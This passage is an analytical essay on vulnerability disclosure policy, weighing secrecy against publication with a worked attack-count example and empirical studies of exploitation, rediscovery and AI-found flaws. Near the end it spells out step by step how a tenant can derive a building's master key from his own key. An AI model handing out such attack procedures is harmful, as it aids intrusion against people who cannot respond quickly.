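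Ozment's reply refutes the claim that p is close to zero, but it is weaker against Rescorla's more generous estimate. The curve behind the half-life implies a chance of about 6 per cent that somebody finds a given flaw within three months, and Ozment says a Microsoft patch usually took less time than that. This is close enough to Rescorla's estimate that the dispute depends on how much harm private attacks do and how to value delay. Ozment's sample also included only people who reported flaws to Microsoft, and they may resemble attackers only loosely. Rescorla wrote on a mailing list in 2004 that the extent of rediscovery was "certainly an open question".

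### How long the maker should get

Rescorla gives little weight to the maker's behaviour, and says in a footnote that there is no good evidence that embarrassment makes companies write better software. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) focuses on the maker instead, and examines how long a body such as CERT/CC should protect a maker from publication while the maker prepares a patch.

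A quick patch costs the maker more than a slow one, so the maker takes too long unless it faces a deadline. The longer it takes, the more likely it is that an attacker has found the flaw independently. In Ozment's summary of an earlier version of the model, neither immediate publication nor permanent secrecy is best for society, and the best deadline is shorter than the maker would choose. Even with the best deadline, the maker will sometimes miss it and users will suffer attacks. The result still holds when some users fail to install the patch.

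This model formalizes Schneier's argument that makers act only under threat. It gives a reason for deadlines like Project Zero's, though not for 90 days in particular. Ozment complains that the model doesn't properly compare the harm from early publication with the risk of rediscovery, a comparison Rescorla thought decisive. He also describes a rival model by Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, in which the right deadline depends on how hard the patch is to write, how dangerous the flaw is and who uses the product. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* presents a third model, in which users decide whether an update is worth the trouble of installing. In that model, disclosure can be the best policy only when attackers can search for new flaws with little effort.

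A deadline that is best for society as a whole may be bad for the slowest users. Calculating the expected number of attacks separately for each kind of defender helps show who gains and who loses.

### A year in numbers

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in an office printer on the first day of a year, and three clinics own that model. One installs patches 10 days after they appear, another takes 60 days and the third never installs them. Rescorla had treated all attackers alike, and Arnold Reinhold objected on the same mailing list that petty criminals and show-offs differ from the organised criminals and governments that may be saving up flaws for later. This example also divides attackers into two kinds, skilled and low-skill. Skilled attackers who know the method for exploiting the flaw succeed against a given clinic at a rate of s = 0.001 a day. Low-skill attackers succeed at a rate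 of u = 0.004 a day, but only once the method is public. K is the chance that skilled attackers already know the method, and d is the patch delay. All the numbers are invented.

If the researcher keeps the flaw secret and nobody fixes it, each clinic can expect K × s × 365 successful attacks over the year. Under full disclosure, both kinds of attacker have the method from the first day. If the maker issues a patch on day 20, a clinic is exposed for 20 + d days and can expect (s + u) × (20 + d) successful attacks.

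Under Project Zero's 90+30 policy, suppose the patch appears on day 90 and the details on day 120. Until day 120 the only danger comes from skilled attackers who already have the method. After that, both kinds of attacker threaten any clinic that still hasn't patched. The expected number is

K × s × (90 + the smaller of d and 30) + (s + u) × (d − 30, or zero if d is less than 30),

and the count stops on day 365 for the clinic that never patches.

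| Policy | K | Patches in 10 days | Patches in 60 days | Never patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy, no fix | 0.3 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 90+30 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 1.26 |
| Secrecy, no fix | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 90+30 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 1.33 |
| Full disclosure | any | 0.15 | 0.40 | 1.83 |

A figure of 0.11 means an average of 11 successful attacks a year for every 100 such clinics. The number is about 37 in years when skilled attackers have the method and zero in years when they don't.

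The clinic that patches in 10 days does best under 90+30 at any K, because it closes the hole before the details come out. The clinic that takes 60 days does better under secrecy when K is 0.3, but better under 90+30 when K is 0.9. The two policies give the same result when the patching time in days, d, equals 30 + 49K, which is about 45 days at K = 0.3 and 74 days at K = 0.9. Any clinic that takes longer than 79 days to patch does better under secrecy even at K = 1, when skilled attackers certainly have the method.

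Real delays in fixing flaws are close enough to these thresholds to matter. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) cites figures from Verizon's annual data breach report on flaws that attackers are known to be using. In 2025, the median time to fix one completely was 43 days, and 16 per cent remained untouched.

The clinic that never patches always does better under secrecy. This doesn't depend on the invented numbers, because publication can add attackers but can't remove any, and a patch doesn't help a clinic that doesn't install it. At K = 0.3, this clinic suffers more than eleven times as many attacks under 90+30 as under secrecy.

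### Adding a private channel

If the researcher tells a bank privately on the first day, the bank might protect itself within 10 days. Under secrecy at K = 0.3, with the same daily rates, it could then expect 0.003 attacks, compared with 0.11 for each clinic. Defenders with a private channel do best under secrecy. Once protected, the bank also has little reason to press for publication or a patch.

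Compared with 90+30, secrecy prevents far more attacks on the clinic that never patches than on the bank, because the clinic faces so many more under 90+30. Secrecy is worse for the clinic that patches in 10 days. It suffers 0.11 attacks instead of 0.03, because nobody tells it about a hole it would have closed.

A private channel can also leak, as Levy argued in 2001. If telling the bank raises K from 0.3 to 0.9, each clinic's figure rises from 0.11 to 0.33, while the bank's rises to 0.009 at most. Nearly all the harm from the leak falls on defenders who were never in the channel.

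### Changing the assumptions

The 90+30 figures hold only if attackers learn nothing until the details appear on day 120. But a patch shows which part of the program has changed, and Rescorla mentions persistent rumours that attackers work backwards from patches to flaws, which AI systems can now help them do. If attackers learn the method from the patch on day 90, the 90+30 figures at K = 0.3 become 0.08, 0.33 and 1.40. The quick clinic still does better than under secrecy but loses most of its advantage. At K = 0.9, the clinic that takes 60 days now expects 0.38 attacks, compared with 0.33 under secrecy, so secrecy is again better for it.

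A silent fix that didn't reveal the flaw would be better still, as Ranum hoped. If the maker released one on day 90, a clinic that installed it in 10 days would expect 0.03 attacks, and a clinic that never installed it would still expect 0.11. Rescorla concedes that such quiet fixes might make looking for flaws worthwhile, but he isn't sure that makers can disguise a patch well enough.

The example also holds K steady, but K should rise as more people look. If it climbs evenly from 0.3 to 1 over the year, the clinic that takes 60 days to patch expects 0.24 attacks under secrecy and 0.20 under 90+30, so secrecy is no longer its best policy. Counting only one year of attacks also favours secrecy. Over three years with K fixed at 0.3, that clinic expects 0.33 attacks under secrecy but still only 0.19 under 90+30, because it patched in the first year. Neither change makes publication the better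 choice for the clinic that never patches. Sistany takes it as settled that finding exploitable flaws no longer requires scarce expertise. If so, K would rise quickly, and low-skill attackers might also be able to find methods that nobody has published.

Two other simplifications affect the results for particular defenders. The example gives the clinic nothing to do until a patch arrives, but an owner of one of the Brother printers could have changed the password by hand. An owner who hears about the flaw on the first day and changes the password within three days faces 0.015 attacks under full disclosure, half the lowest figure for any clinic in the table. The example also never lets the low-skill rate fall, although Rescorla suggests that attackers may lose interest in old flaws, so the figures of more than one attack a year for the clinic that never patches are probably too high. But even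 with no low-skill attackers, this clinic would face 0.28 attacks under 90+30 at K = 0.3, compared with 0.11 under secrecy, because publication also informs any skilled attackers who lacked the method.

The better policy also depends on the target. If skilled attackers prefer banks, a bank without a private channel might face s = 0.01 instead of 0.001. With a patch delay of 60 days and K = 0.3, it would expect 1.10 attacks under secrecy and 0.78 under 90+30. The bank would therefore want publication in circumstances where an equally slow clinic would want secrecy. This may partly explain why experts who advise large firms have been so confident that publication is right.

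The example's largest omission is how the maker responds to publication. It assumes that a patch arrives on day 20, on day 90 or never, but in Arora, Telang and Xu's model those dates depend on what the maker fears. Anderson's team once gave a company a grace period, and the company spent all of it arguing about which department was to blame. In another case, makers told customers that published attacks were "not important", and the customers did nothing. If makers do respond to threats, publishing one flaw may speed up the repair of later ones, and programmers who read about it may avoid repeating it. A count of attacks through a single flaw doesn't include these benefits. A clinic that never patches would receive them only when it bought a new printer.

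People who choose between secrecy and publication may decide for reasons unrelated to the number of attacks. Swire (2006), in *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, argues that companies and agencies have competitive as well as security motives when deciding what to reveal, and that their choices can differ widely from what would be best for everyone. A printer maker that would lose sales over a published flaw has a reason to keep it secret whatever the value of K.

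## Do attacks rise after a method is published, and who is hit?

In the printer example, low-skill attackers were assumed to join in once a method is public and then do more damage than the skilled ones. Several research teams have tried to find out whether real attackers behave this way, but they all face the problem that attacks on a secret flaw usually go unnoticed. If nobody detects attacks before publication and many people look for them afterwards, attacks will seem to rise even if they haven't.

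### Three flaws from the 1990s

*Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000) uses incident reports that CERT/CC received between 1996 and 1999. It counts the confirmed break-ins per month for each of the three flaws that appeared most often in those reports.

The first flaw was in phf, a small program that came with two popular web servers and let visitors look up names and telephone numbers. Jennifer Myers posted the details on Bugtraq on 5 February 1996, and instructions for fixing the flaw followed within weeks. In June somebody released a script, a ready-made program that carried out the attack. Break-ins stayed rare until August, then rose sharply, and they continued until November 1998.

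The other two cases followed the same order. A researcher published a flaw in the mail software IMAP, and a patch for it, on 2 March 1997, and a script that exploited the flaw appeared on 1 May. CERT/CC announced a flaw in BIND, which translates internet names into numerical addresses, on 8 April 1998, and attackers automated attacks on it almost two months later. In all three cases, a patch had been available for at least a month before anyone reported a break-in.

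Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh concluded that scripting, not disclosure alone, sets off widespread attacks. They added that disclosure might still be an indirect cause, because a script can only come after it. The phf reports also suggest that most of the attackers had little skill and were running another person's tool. The flaw let an intruder run any command on the server, and someone who understood it could have done much worse than copy the password file. But that was all the script did, and most of the reported intruders did no more.

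This supports Schneier's view that distributing easy-to-use exploits is irresponsible, and part of Culp's complaint about step-by-step instructions. But publishing the details without an exploit gives users only limited time, since in these cases a script appeared within two to four months. Users had even less time with a second IMAP flaw. An anonymous poster released the details and a script on the same day in July 1998, six days after users had received a link to the fix, and break-ins then rose again.

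Attackers exploited the BIND flaw successfully for about six months and the other two flaws for a year or more. Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh attribute the difference to more active management of BIND, which is part of the internet's basic infrastructure. The last phf victims could have closed the hole more than two years earlier. Applying available fixes could have prevented almost all the reported break-ins, although the researchers accept that prompt patching would mainly have stopped nuisance attacks by script kiddies, not more sophisticated attacks.

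Their counts depend on victims noticing a break-in, working out its cause and choosing to report it. Most organisations prefer not to report break-ins, and a clinic with no IT staff might not notice one. The researchers could not confirm rumours that attackers had known about the BIND flaw for months before the announcement. Their study covers only the three most reported flaws, so it contains no examples of published flaws that attackers ignored.

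Browne, Arbaugh and colleagues (2000), in *A Trend Analysis of Exploitations*, found that the same equation fitted the reports for all three flaws:

C = I + S√M

C is the total number of incidents reported, M is the time since exploitation began, and I and S are constants estimated from the data. If I is small, half the incidents of the first 100 days happen in the first 25, because the square root of 25 is half the square root of 100. The next 300 days bring as many incidents as the first 100. An owner who patches early avoids most of the attacks, while one who never patches keeps being attacked, though less and less often. The formula is based on only three flaws, so it may not hold for others.

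### Fourteen decoys

*Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) used records from 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers, so its data did not depend on victims' reports. A honeypot has no legitimate users, so attacks are easy to tell from ordinary traffic. The decoys recorded everything sent to them during nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. The researchers then searched the recordings for attacks on 328 flaws chosen at random from a public database.

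Recordings partly solve the problem of unnoticed attacks. Some of the 328 flaws were still secret when the decoys were running, but the researchers could search the recordings for attacks on them once the details were known.

Attackers tried only 44 of the 328 flaws. Counting each flaw once for every period in which someone attacked it gives 153 cases, and in 37 of those the flaw was not yet public. So some attackers had secret methods and used them on machines of no particular value. But the sample included only flaws that eventually reached a public database, so the study cannot show how often attackers use flaws that stay secret.

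Arora and colleagues first estimated the effect of publication by comparing how attacks on secret, published and patched flaws changed from one period to the next. They then ran a regression that controlled for lasting differences between flaws and for busy and quiet periods. The table shows the estimated change in attacks per computer per day.

| Change in the flaw's status | Comparing changes between periods | Regression |
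|---|---|---|
| From secret to published without a patch | +0.74 | +0.11 |
| From published to patched | −0.48 | +0.17 |
| From secret to published with a patch | +0.25 | +0.28 |

Both methods show more attacks after publication, but they give conflicting results on whether patching a flaw that is already public reduces attacks. A third model, which accounts for the time since publication and since the patch, suggests that it does. That model may be right about the direction of the effects, but its estimates of their size are hard to believe, because it also predicts about 35 attacks a day on a single computer a year after publication, while the averages in the raw data were all below one.

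Contrary to the estimates, the raw averages show fewer attacks on patched flaws (0.07 per computer per day) than on secret ones (0.55). The patched flaws were mostly old, averaging more than two years in age, so the difference probably reflects attackers' preference for new flaws more than any benefit of publication.

On the decoys, the first attack came an average of 40 days after a flaw was published without a patch, but only 16 days after one was published with a patch. Arora and colleagues take this as evidence that attackers learn from patches. A clinic that patched in 10 days would have done so before the average first attack, while one that took 60 days would have patched 44 days after it.

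They also argue that attacking a published flaw makes little sense once a patch is available, unless many users are slow to install it.

Honeypots attract attackers who try every machine they can reach, but miss those who choose a specific victim. This is a serious limitation for studying banks, but it matters less for clinics, which have most reason to expect indiscriminate attacks. The honeypots also counted attempts rather than damage and had no real owners, so they can't show whether the poorest owners suffer most.

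### Eleven million computers

*Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) used records from 11 million Windows computers in everyday use. The owners ran Symantec security software and had agreed to let the company log the program files they downloaded. When Symantec later identified a file as malicious and linked it to a particular flaw, the researchers could look up when the file had first appeared. If it had appeared before the flaw became public, they had found a zero-day attack, even if nobody had noticed it at the time.

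They found 18 flaws that attackers had used in this way between 2008 and 2011. Nobody had previously reported zero-day attacks on 11 of them. The attacks went on for 19 days to 30 months before the flaws became public, and for 312 days on average. The true average may be longer, because the logs began only in February 2008.

Before disclosure, attacks using 15 of the 18 flaws reached only one to 102 computers each, for a total of 236 out of 11 million, or about one in 47,000. A clinic with nothing unusual to steal would have been at little risk from these attacks.

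The other three flaws affected about 20,000, 450,000 and 1.5 million computers before they were public. The worms Conficker and Stuxnet, among other programs, used the two flaws that affected the most computers. If the figures are right, secrecy did not protect ordinary owners in these cases. The figures may be too high, because the method counts downloads of a malicious file, which may not have infected the computer, and some malicious programs use more than one flaw to spread.

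After disclosure, the number of attacks on these flaws increased by a factor of 2 to 100,000, and the number of different malicious files using them increased by a factor of 183 to 85,000. Bilge and Dumitras think attackers were copying proven exploits into other malicious software on a large scale.

The figure of 100,000 is the most dramatic in this literature, but it compares two different measures. The researchers counted file downloads before disclosure and detections by antivirus software after it. Antivirus companies write new detection rules when a flaw becomes public, so some of the increase may come from better detection. Measurement error is unlikely to explain all of an increase of several orders of magnitude, but the exact multiple is too unreliable to use in a calculation.

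Attacks may also begin to rise before a flaw is published, and for reasons other than publication. Attackers who expect a flaw to become public soon have an incentive to use it while they can. In 2011, the attackers who broke into the security company RSA sent their exploit to 15 organisations in the two weeks before the flaw was disclosed. Heavy use can also reveal a flaw and so lead to its publication.

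When Bilge and Dumitras were writing, 58 per cent of the antivirus rules linked to the 18 flaws were still detecting attacks, including some on flaws disclosed more than three years earlier. Rescorla may be right that attackers lose interest in old flaws, but these results and the long run of phf break-ins suggest that it can take years.

Data from 11 million computers still give an incomplete picture of secret attacks. The method found only flaws that eventually became public, and it missed 24 zero-days that Symantec's analysts had identified over the same years. Many of those attacks used documents, websites or files that changed form from one victim to the next. The method also excluded everyone who did not run Symantec's software, and people who install security software may be more careful than average.

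### Full and coordinated disclosure compared

Full disclosure and coordinated disclosure both end in publication, so a rise in attacks after publication does not settle which is better. Sam Ransbotham and Sabyasachi Mitra compared the two using 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms, according to their article for LSE Business Review. These systems monitor network traffic and raise an alert when it resembles a known attack.

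*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) found that full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more firms. It also raised the risk of a first attack after someone had reported the flaw. Attacks started and ended sooner under full disclosure, but the total number was about the same with or without it.

Ransbotham and Mitra infer that defenders reacted faster too. Attackers give up on a method when it stops working, so an early end to the attacks suggests that firms had protected themselves early. They do not conclude that coordinated disclosure is better, though their results could easily be read that way.

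The total number of attacks can stay the same while the victims change. Suppose full disclosure moves 100 attacks from the third month to the first. A firm that protects itself within a week of hearing the news avoids most of them, whereas under coordinated disclosure it might not have known until later. A clinic that takes 60 days to patch would have been safe in the third month but is exposed in the first. The study gives no separate results for organizations like these, so this example is only one possibility consistent with its totals.

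These results also suggest that the clinic that never patches can benefit if attackers abandon a method once enough other people have protected themselves. But how much it benefits depends on whether attackers leave, and many of those in Symantec's records had not.

In the LSE article, Ransbotham and Mitra suggest that weaker, poorer or less sophisticated groups may bear more of the harm from disclosure. They also suggest that publication helps defenders less when they are already overworked, which fits Nather's account. They offer both points as policy considerations, not results, and their data could hardly have tested the first, because a firm with an intrusion detection system and someone to read its alerts is not under-resourced in Nather's sense.

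Some programmes, such as ZDI, pay for reports of flaws. They tell the maker and usually give their own paying subscribers early protection, so they are both private channels and a form of coordinated disclosure. Ransbotham and Mitra also studied these programmes, with Jon Ramsey of the security company SecureWorks. Their 2012 paper, *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?*, found that attacks on flaws reported this way were fewer, spread less widely and carried a lower risk.

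An earlier conference paper with the same title, Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey (2008), gives more detail and a slightly different answer. It covered 13,249 flaws, of which only 345 came through the paid programmes. Attackers were as likely to eventually exploit those 345 as the rest, but they took longer to start and made fewer attempts. The delay helps only defenders who eventually patch, though fewer attempts might also help those who never do.

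The comparison is weaker than it looks because the two groups of flaws differed from the start. Ransbotham and colleagues note that attackers were the first to find many of the flaws that became public by other routes. Those flaws would have attracted more attacks regardless of how they were disclosed. The paid programmes received flaws from researchers who had found them before attackers did, or at least independently.

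The 2008 paper also cites a theoretical objection to the paid programmes. A company that sells early protection gains when non-subscribers are in more danger, so it has an incentive to let information leak. Its reputation would suffer if customers found out, but even without a deliberate leak, attackers can learn about a flaw by taking apart the protection the company sends to subscribers.

All these results come from alerts for attacks that somebody had already learned to recognise. This type of intrusion detection system works from a list of known patterns, which doesn't include truly secret methods. The studies can therefore compare two ways of publishing a flaw, but not publication with permanent secrecy.

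### How quickly attacks now follow disclosure

The data in these studies are at least 14 years old, and attackers now seem to move much faster. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) covers 3,549 pairs of a flaw and its exploit, drawn from ten sources. For flaws from 2018, the median delay between disclosure and exploitation was 771 days. By 2021 it had dropped to 68 days and by 2023 to just over five, and in 2025 there was no delay at all. Over the same years, the share of these flaws that had a working exploit on or before the day of disclosure rose from 19 to 54 per cent.

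Verizon's figures on repair times suggest that very few clinics can patch fast enough if attackers start within days. But there are several reasons to be careful with the trend.

The dataset contains only flaws that have an exploit. Most flaws never have one that anyone uses. In the decoy study, for example, attackers tried 44 of 328. The median of zero therefore describes the flaws that attackers wanted, not the typical published flaw.

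If the dataset sorts flaws by year of disclosure, exploits also seem to arrive faster in recent years than they really do. A flaw disclosed in 2018 has had about eight years to acquire a late exploit, which can enter the data with a delay of 1,000 days or more, while a flaw disclosed in late 2025 has had less than a year. Even if attackers' habits had not changed since 2018, the 2025 group would have a short median delay because its slow cases have not happened yet. This effect can't explain the rising number of exploits that exist before disclosure, unless slow cases would greatly enlarge the 2025 total, but it could considerably exaggerate the fall in the median.

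"Exploit" can also mean either a researcher's demonstration or a criminal's attack, and combining ten sources risks mixing the two. Mayoral-Vilches works at Alias Robotics, which develops AI agents for security, and argues that human-paced security is finished, so he has an interest in finding a steep decline. The fitted curve predicts a median of one day by 2028, although the median had supposedly reached zero by 2025.

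The median delay is zero because 54 per cent of the exploits existed on or before the day of disclosure. In many of these cases somebody already had the method, so the figure doesn't mean that attackers typically read an announcement and build an exploit the same day. Advocates of publication could use the figure to argue that secrecy was protecting nobody, and advocates of secrecy could reply that a few people had the method before disclosure and everybody had it afterwards, which is the pattern that Bilge and Dumitras found.

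AI has made it easier to turn a published description into an attack. Mayoral-Vilches cites an experiment from April 2024 in which an agent built on the language model GPT-4 tried to exploit 15 real flaws that were already public. It exploited 13 of them (87 per cent) when given their published descriptions, but only one (7 per cent) without them.

This is an unusually direct measurement of how much publication can help an unskilled attacker. It suggests that the delay between disclosing a flaw and scripting an attack, which lasted for months in the 1990s, may no longer offer much protection. But the test was small and used an old model. Later agents have found flaws that nobody had described to them, including 34 previously unknown ones in a single benchmark run, so published descriptions may now make less difference.

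### Hotel guests and car owners

The studies count attacks on machines but contain very little information about the machines' owners. Victims are easier to identify when the method is used to open doors or start cars.

In 2012 a researcher published a way to open a common type of electronic hotel lock made by Onity. Burglars then used the method to steal from guests' rooms, without needing to discover it themselves. Guests could not inspect or repair the locks, so they were in an even weaker position than the clinic's receptionist, who can change a printer password. Only the hotel could make the repair, which involved hardware on every affected door.

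In 2024, the researchers who found a way to open Saflok hotel locks announced the flaw but withheld important details, because hotels still had many locks to update. Hotel managers could learn from the announcement that their locks needed attention, without burglars learning how to open them. This approach works only if managers act on the warning before somebody else discovers the missing details, and anyone trying to do so can learn from the announcement where to look.

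One researcher published and the others held back, but a difference in burglaries between the two lock cases would not show which policy was better. The cases differ in too many other ways, including the locks, the repairs and the skill needed for the attack.

Many Hyundai and Kia cars in the United States lacked an immobiliser, a device that prevents the engine from starting without the right key. Videos on social media, rather than a researcher, spread a method of stealing them, and insurance claims for theft rose steeply. The people who copied the videos were low-skill attackers. Their victims owned ordinary cars and had no quick way to add an immobiliser, although owners who heard about the thefts could buy a steering-wheel lock.

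No disclosure policy for researchers would have prevented this, since the people spreading the method were not following one. The makers also could not have kept the weakness secret indefinitely, because it was a missing part that anyone could look for. The videos increased the number of people who knew how to exploit it.

Famous cases like these show that unskilled people can use a public method against owners who can't respond in time, as advocates of secrecy fear. They can't show how often publication leads to crime, because people forget the published lock-picking methods that no burglar ever tried.

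The car thefts also show the pressure on makers that Schneier described. Hyundai and Kia offered owners a free software update after the thefts had become a national story. The cars had lacked immobilisers for years before that, which left owners at risk from any thief who knew. The publicity helped to produce a repair, but partly through the thefts themselves, and the update did not help owners whose cars had already been stolen. It protected only the cars whose owners heard about it and had it installed.

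## How long do secret methods stay secret, and who is left unprotected meanwhile?

A thief could tell that a Kia had no immobiliser by looking for one, but a flaw deep inside a program can stay hidden for years. In the printer example, the clinic that took 60 days to patch did better under secrecy only when K, the chance that skilled attackers already know the method, was low. Attackers don't report what they find, so nobody can measure K directly. Researchers have measured how often two parties independently find the same flaw, which is a close proxy.

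### Two estimates of rediscovery

RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, examines a private stock of more than 200 zero-day exploits collected between 2002 and 2016, and checks which of the underlying flaws others had since made public. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) uses public bug reports to count how often a second party reported a serious flaw in Chrome, Firefox, Android or the encryption library OpenSSL before the maker had fixed it.

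| | RAND | Herr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | About 200 exploits in a private stock | 2,679 flaws reported to makers |
| What counts as rediscovery | An outsider makes the flaw public | A second party reports it before the patch |
| Main result | 5.76% in the median year | 12.7% of all the flaws |
| Other results | 0.87% in the median 90 days; 40% over 14 years | From 3.5% (OpenSSL) to 21.9% (Android) |

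The second study, *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* (Schneier on Security, 2017), first reported that people independently found 15 to 20 per cent of flaws at least twice within a year. Herr and colleagues then discovered that the Chrome database labels they had relied on marked some reports as duplicates when one person, or Google's own testing software, had sent both. They checked the reports by hand and published lower figures three months later. They also removed a calculation suggesting that rediscovery of flaws held by the American government might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected each year.

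Much of the remaining gap comes from differences between the samples. RAND's stock resembled what a government might use for spying, and people who build such exploits look for different flaws with different techniques. People who report flaws to Google often use similar tools and hope for the same rewards, so they are more likely to find the same ones. The printer researcher was probably more like them than like the owners of RAND's stock, since anyone could buy a Brother printer and study it.

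Herr and colleagues describe their figures as annual rates, but their count, like Ozment's, stops when the patch appears. More than 60 per cent of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. The count would presumably have been higher if the makers had left the flaws unpatched for a full year. Some rediscoveries also go unrecorded. Two teams found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other after it had gone unnoticed for years, but OpenSSL's own list credits only one.

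Neither study can detect someone who finds a flaw and says nothing. If two governments had held the same exploit in 2010 and neither had disclosed it, RAND would have counted no rediscovery. Both rates are therefore imperfect guides to K, and probably too low for flaws that criminals or governments look for.

### From one year to ten

An annual rate of about 6 per cent sounds reassuring, but a clinic may keep a printer for ten years. If the chance of rediscovery in any one year is r, and stays the same, the chance that somebody finds the flaw within n years is

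1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

With RAND's 5.76 per cent, this comes to 16 per cent after three years, 26 per cent after five and 45 per cent after ten.

The formula is rough. It predicts that outsiders will rediscover 56 per cent of exploits over 14 years, while RAND found 40 per cent. One reason may be that some exploits joined the stock late, leaving less time for rediscovery. The rate also varied. Outsiders found flaws faster after 2008, and when they found one at all, it was often within the first year. RAND estimates that a quarter of exploits last no more than about 18 months, while another quarter last more than nine and a half years. A flaw that has already stayed secret for five years may therefore be more likely to stay secret than one found last month.

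By Rescorla's test, these figures favour secrecy. Even if private attacks do as much damage as public ones, reporting a flaw is worthwhile only when the chance of rediscovery exceeds 50 per cent, and RAND's rate doesn't reach that level within ten years. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* draws a similar conclusion about the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which American officials decide whether to tell the maker about a flaw or keep it for spying. If rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, officials acting in good faith would seldom vote to disclose.

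RAND was more cautious, noting that the small overlap could mean either that flaws are very hard to find or that there are so many that two people seldom find the same one. If there are that many, repairing one protects users only modestly, as Lindstrom argued. But RAND accepted that some people would want every flaw disclosed if an enemy had any chance of finding it, given how severe the consequences could be.

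### When everyone has the same tool

These studies cover a period before large language models could search code for flaws. In April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, an open-source maintainer, wrote on a security mailing list that he was tempted to stop keeping reports of flaws found with language models secret, because he suspected that anyone else could easily find the same flaws. Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at the software company Red Hat, replied that independent groups were reporting the same flaws to his team while the first report was still under embargo.

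Other maintainers also received duplicate reports. In the thread *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, greg k-h said that duplicate reports about the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, arrived within the few days it took to merge a fix. Bagnall (2026) estimated that Samba, a file-sharing program, received more than one report for "maybe a third" of its valid security bugs. That is well above the 12.7 per cent that Herr and colleagues found, though it is one developer's impression of one project.

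The kernel's security list received two or three reports a week around 2024 and five to ten a day in early 2026, according to Willy Tarreau, quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026). Most of the recent reports were correct, and duplicates had begun to arrive daily. Some of the increase in duplicates would have happened with any tool, because more people searching the same code will find the same flaws more often. But the kernel's new documentation, quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, says that flaws found with AI surface among several researchers "often on the same day", which suggests that their tools are leading them to the same flaws.

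The most quoted story comes from Himanshu Anand, a security researcher who reported a flaw that let customers of an online shop get expensive goods for free. The shop told him that ten other people had reported it in the previous six weeks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Standard 90-day vulnerability disclosure policy is likely dead thanks to AI*. This is one anecdote about an unnamed shop, and a flaw that lets people get goods for free may attract unusual interest. Anand (2026) also tells the story to support the thesis in his title, *The 90 day disclosure policy is dead*.

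*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) gives a better idea of how much two users' results overlap. In a controlled comparison, it ran each of several language models twice on a benchmark of software flaws. One model, GLM-5.3, found 127 confirmed flaws in its first run. Its second run found 115, including 82 (65 per cent) of the first 127 and 33 new ones. The overlap was larger for some models and smaller for others. If two strangers each ran GLM-5.3 once in this way on the same program, each would probably find most of the other's flaws. The overlap might be smaller if they used different models or instructions, but an attacker can also run a model more than twice.

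Old secrets may also be less safe than the surviving flaws in RAND's data suggest. *SoK* (2026), a review of how well language models find flaws, reports that the number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026. People reported severe flaws at least ten years old several times more often than before. Most of that increase followed the overall rise in reports, but the share of old flaws also grew by 6 to 9 percentage points, and some had lasted a decade because nobody had looked hard enough.

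Maintainers disagree about what to do. Bachmeyer (2026) argues that they should treat any flaw found with a public language model as already known, since a criminal may have run the same search. He wants maintainers to fix such flaws in the open, because working in secret takes extra effort and can delay the patch. The Linux kernel project has adopted a version of this rule. In May, Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds, said its private security list had become "almost entirely unmanageable". According to *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports* in Tom's Hardware, the project's new documentation requires people to report AI-found flaws publicly.

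A vendor called ROI AI objected on the mailing list that public reports put maintainers under pressure and help attackers. It said it had sent about a dozen flaws to one large project and nobody had called any of them duplicates. Bachmeyer replied that many projects no longer answer AI-generated reports they consider invalid, so the lack of such replies proves little. Bagnall's stronger objection was that language models also make it easier to turn a patch or an announcement into an exploit. Even if hiding a flaw is pointless, it may still help if everyone who ships the affected software releases the fix at the same time.

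A cloud company can install a new Linux kernel within hours, but a clinic whose scanner runs on Linux has to wait for the scanner's maker to adapt the fix and then for somebody to install it. If developers write the fix in public, attackers can study it while the clinic waits.

But AI weakens the best argument for keeping the flaw secret to protect the clinic, which is that low-skill attackers have to wait for publication. If they can use a language model to find the flaw, they don't have to wait. How soon that becomes common depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind the best ones.

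### What the locksmiths knew

Many secrets spread through a trade while its customers remain ignorant of them. Rediscovery rates are based on a different case, in which one party holds a secret until another finds it.

In a building with master keys, each lock opens with the tenant's own key and with a master key that opens every door. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed how a tenant could work out the master from his own key. The tenant copies his key but leaves one notch uncut, then files that notch down a step at a time, trying the lock after each step. If the lock opens at a depth that differs from his own key's, he has found the master's depth at that position. He then repeats the process for the other notches. With six notches and ten possible depths, this takes at most 54 tries because he tests each position separately, while guessing the whole key could take up to a million.

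Locksmiths sent Blaze angry emails when newspapers reported his work in January 2003. But *To Tell or Not to Tell* (Fisher, 2003) reports that locksmiths and criminals had known the method for decades. Blaze wrote that he had been told the industry had known about it for over a century and had chosen "not even [to] warn its customers". Locksmiths sometimes used the method to replace a paying customer's lost master key.

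This secrecy left schools, for example, unprotected. A head teacher didn't need to understand how to file a key, but she did need to know that anyone with a classroom key might be able to make a master. She could then have put the exam papers behind a separate lock, which would have cost very little, without replacing every lock in the building.

Publication also made the method available to any pupil with a metal file. Fisher offers no evidence that criminals already knew it, and locksmiths could have known it for a century without many burglars learning it. Nobody seems to have counted break-ins before and after Blaze's paper, so it is hard to tell whether the benefit to schools that heard the warning outweighed the harm to schools that didn't.

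### The radios with a short key

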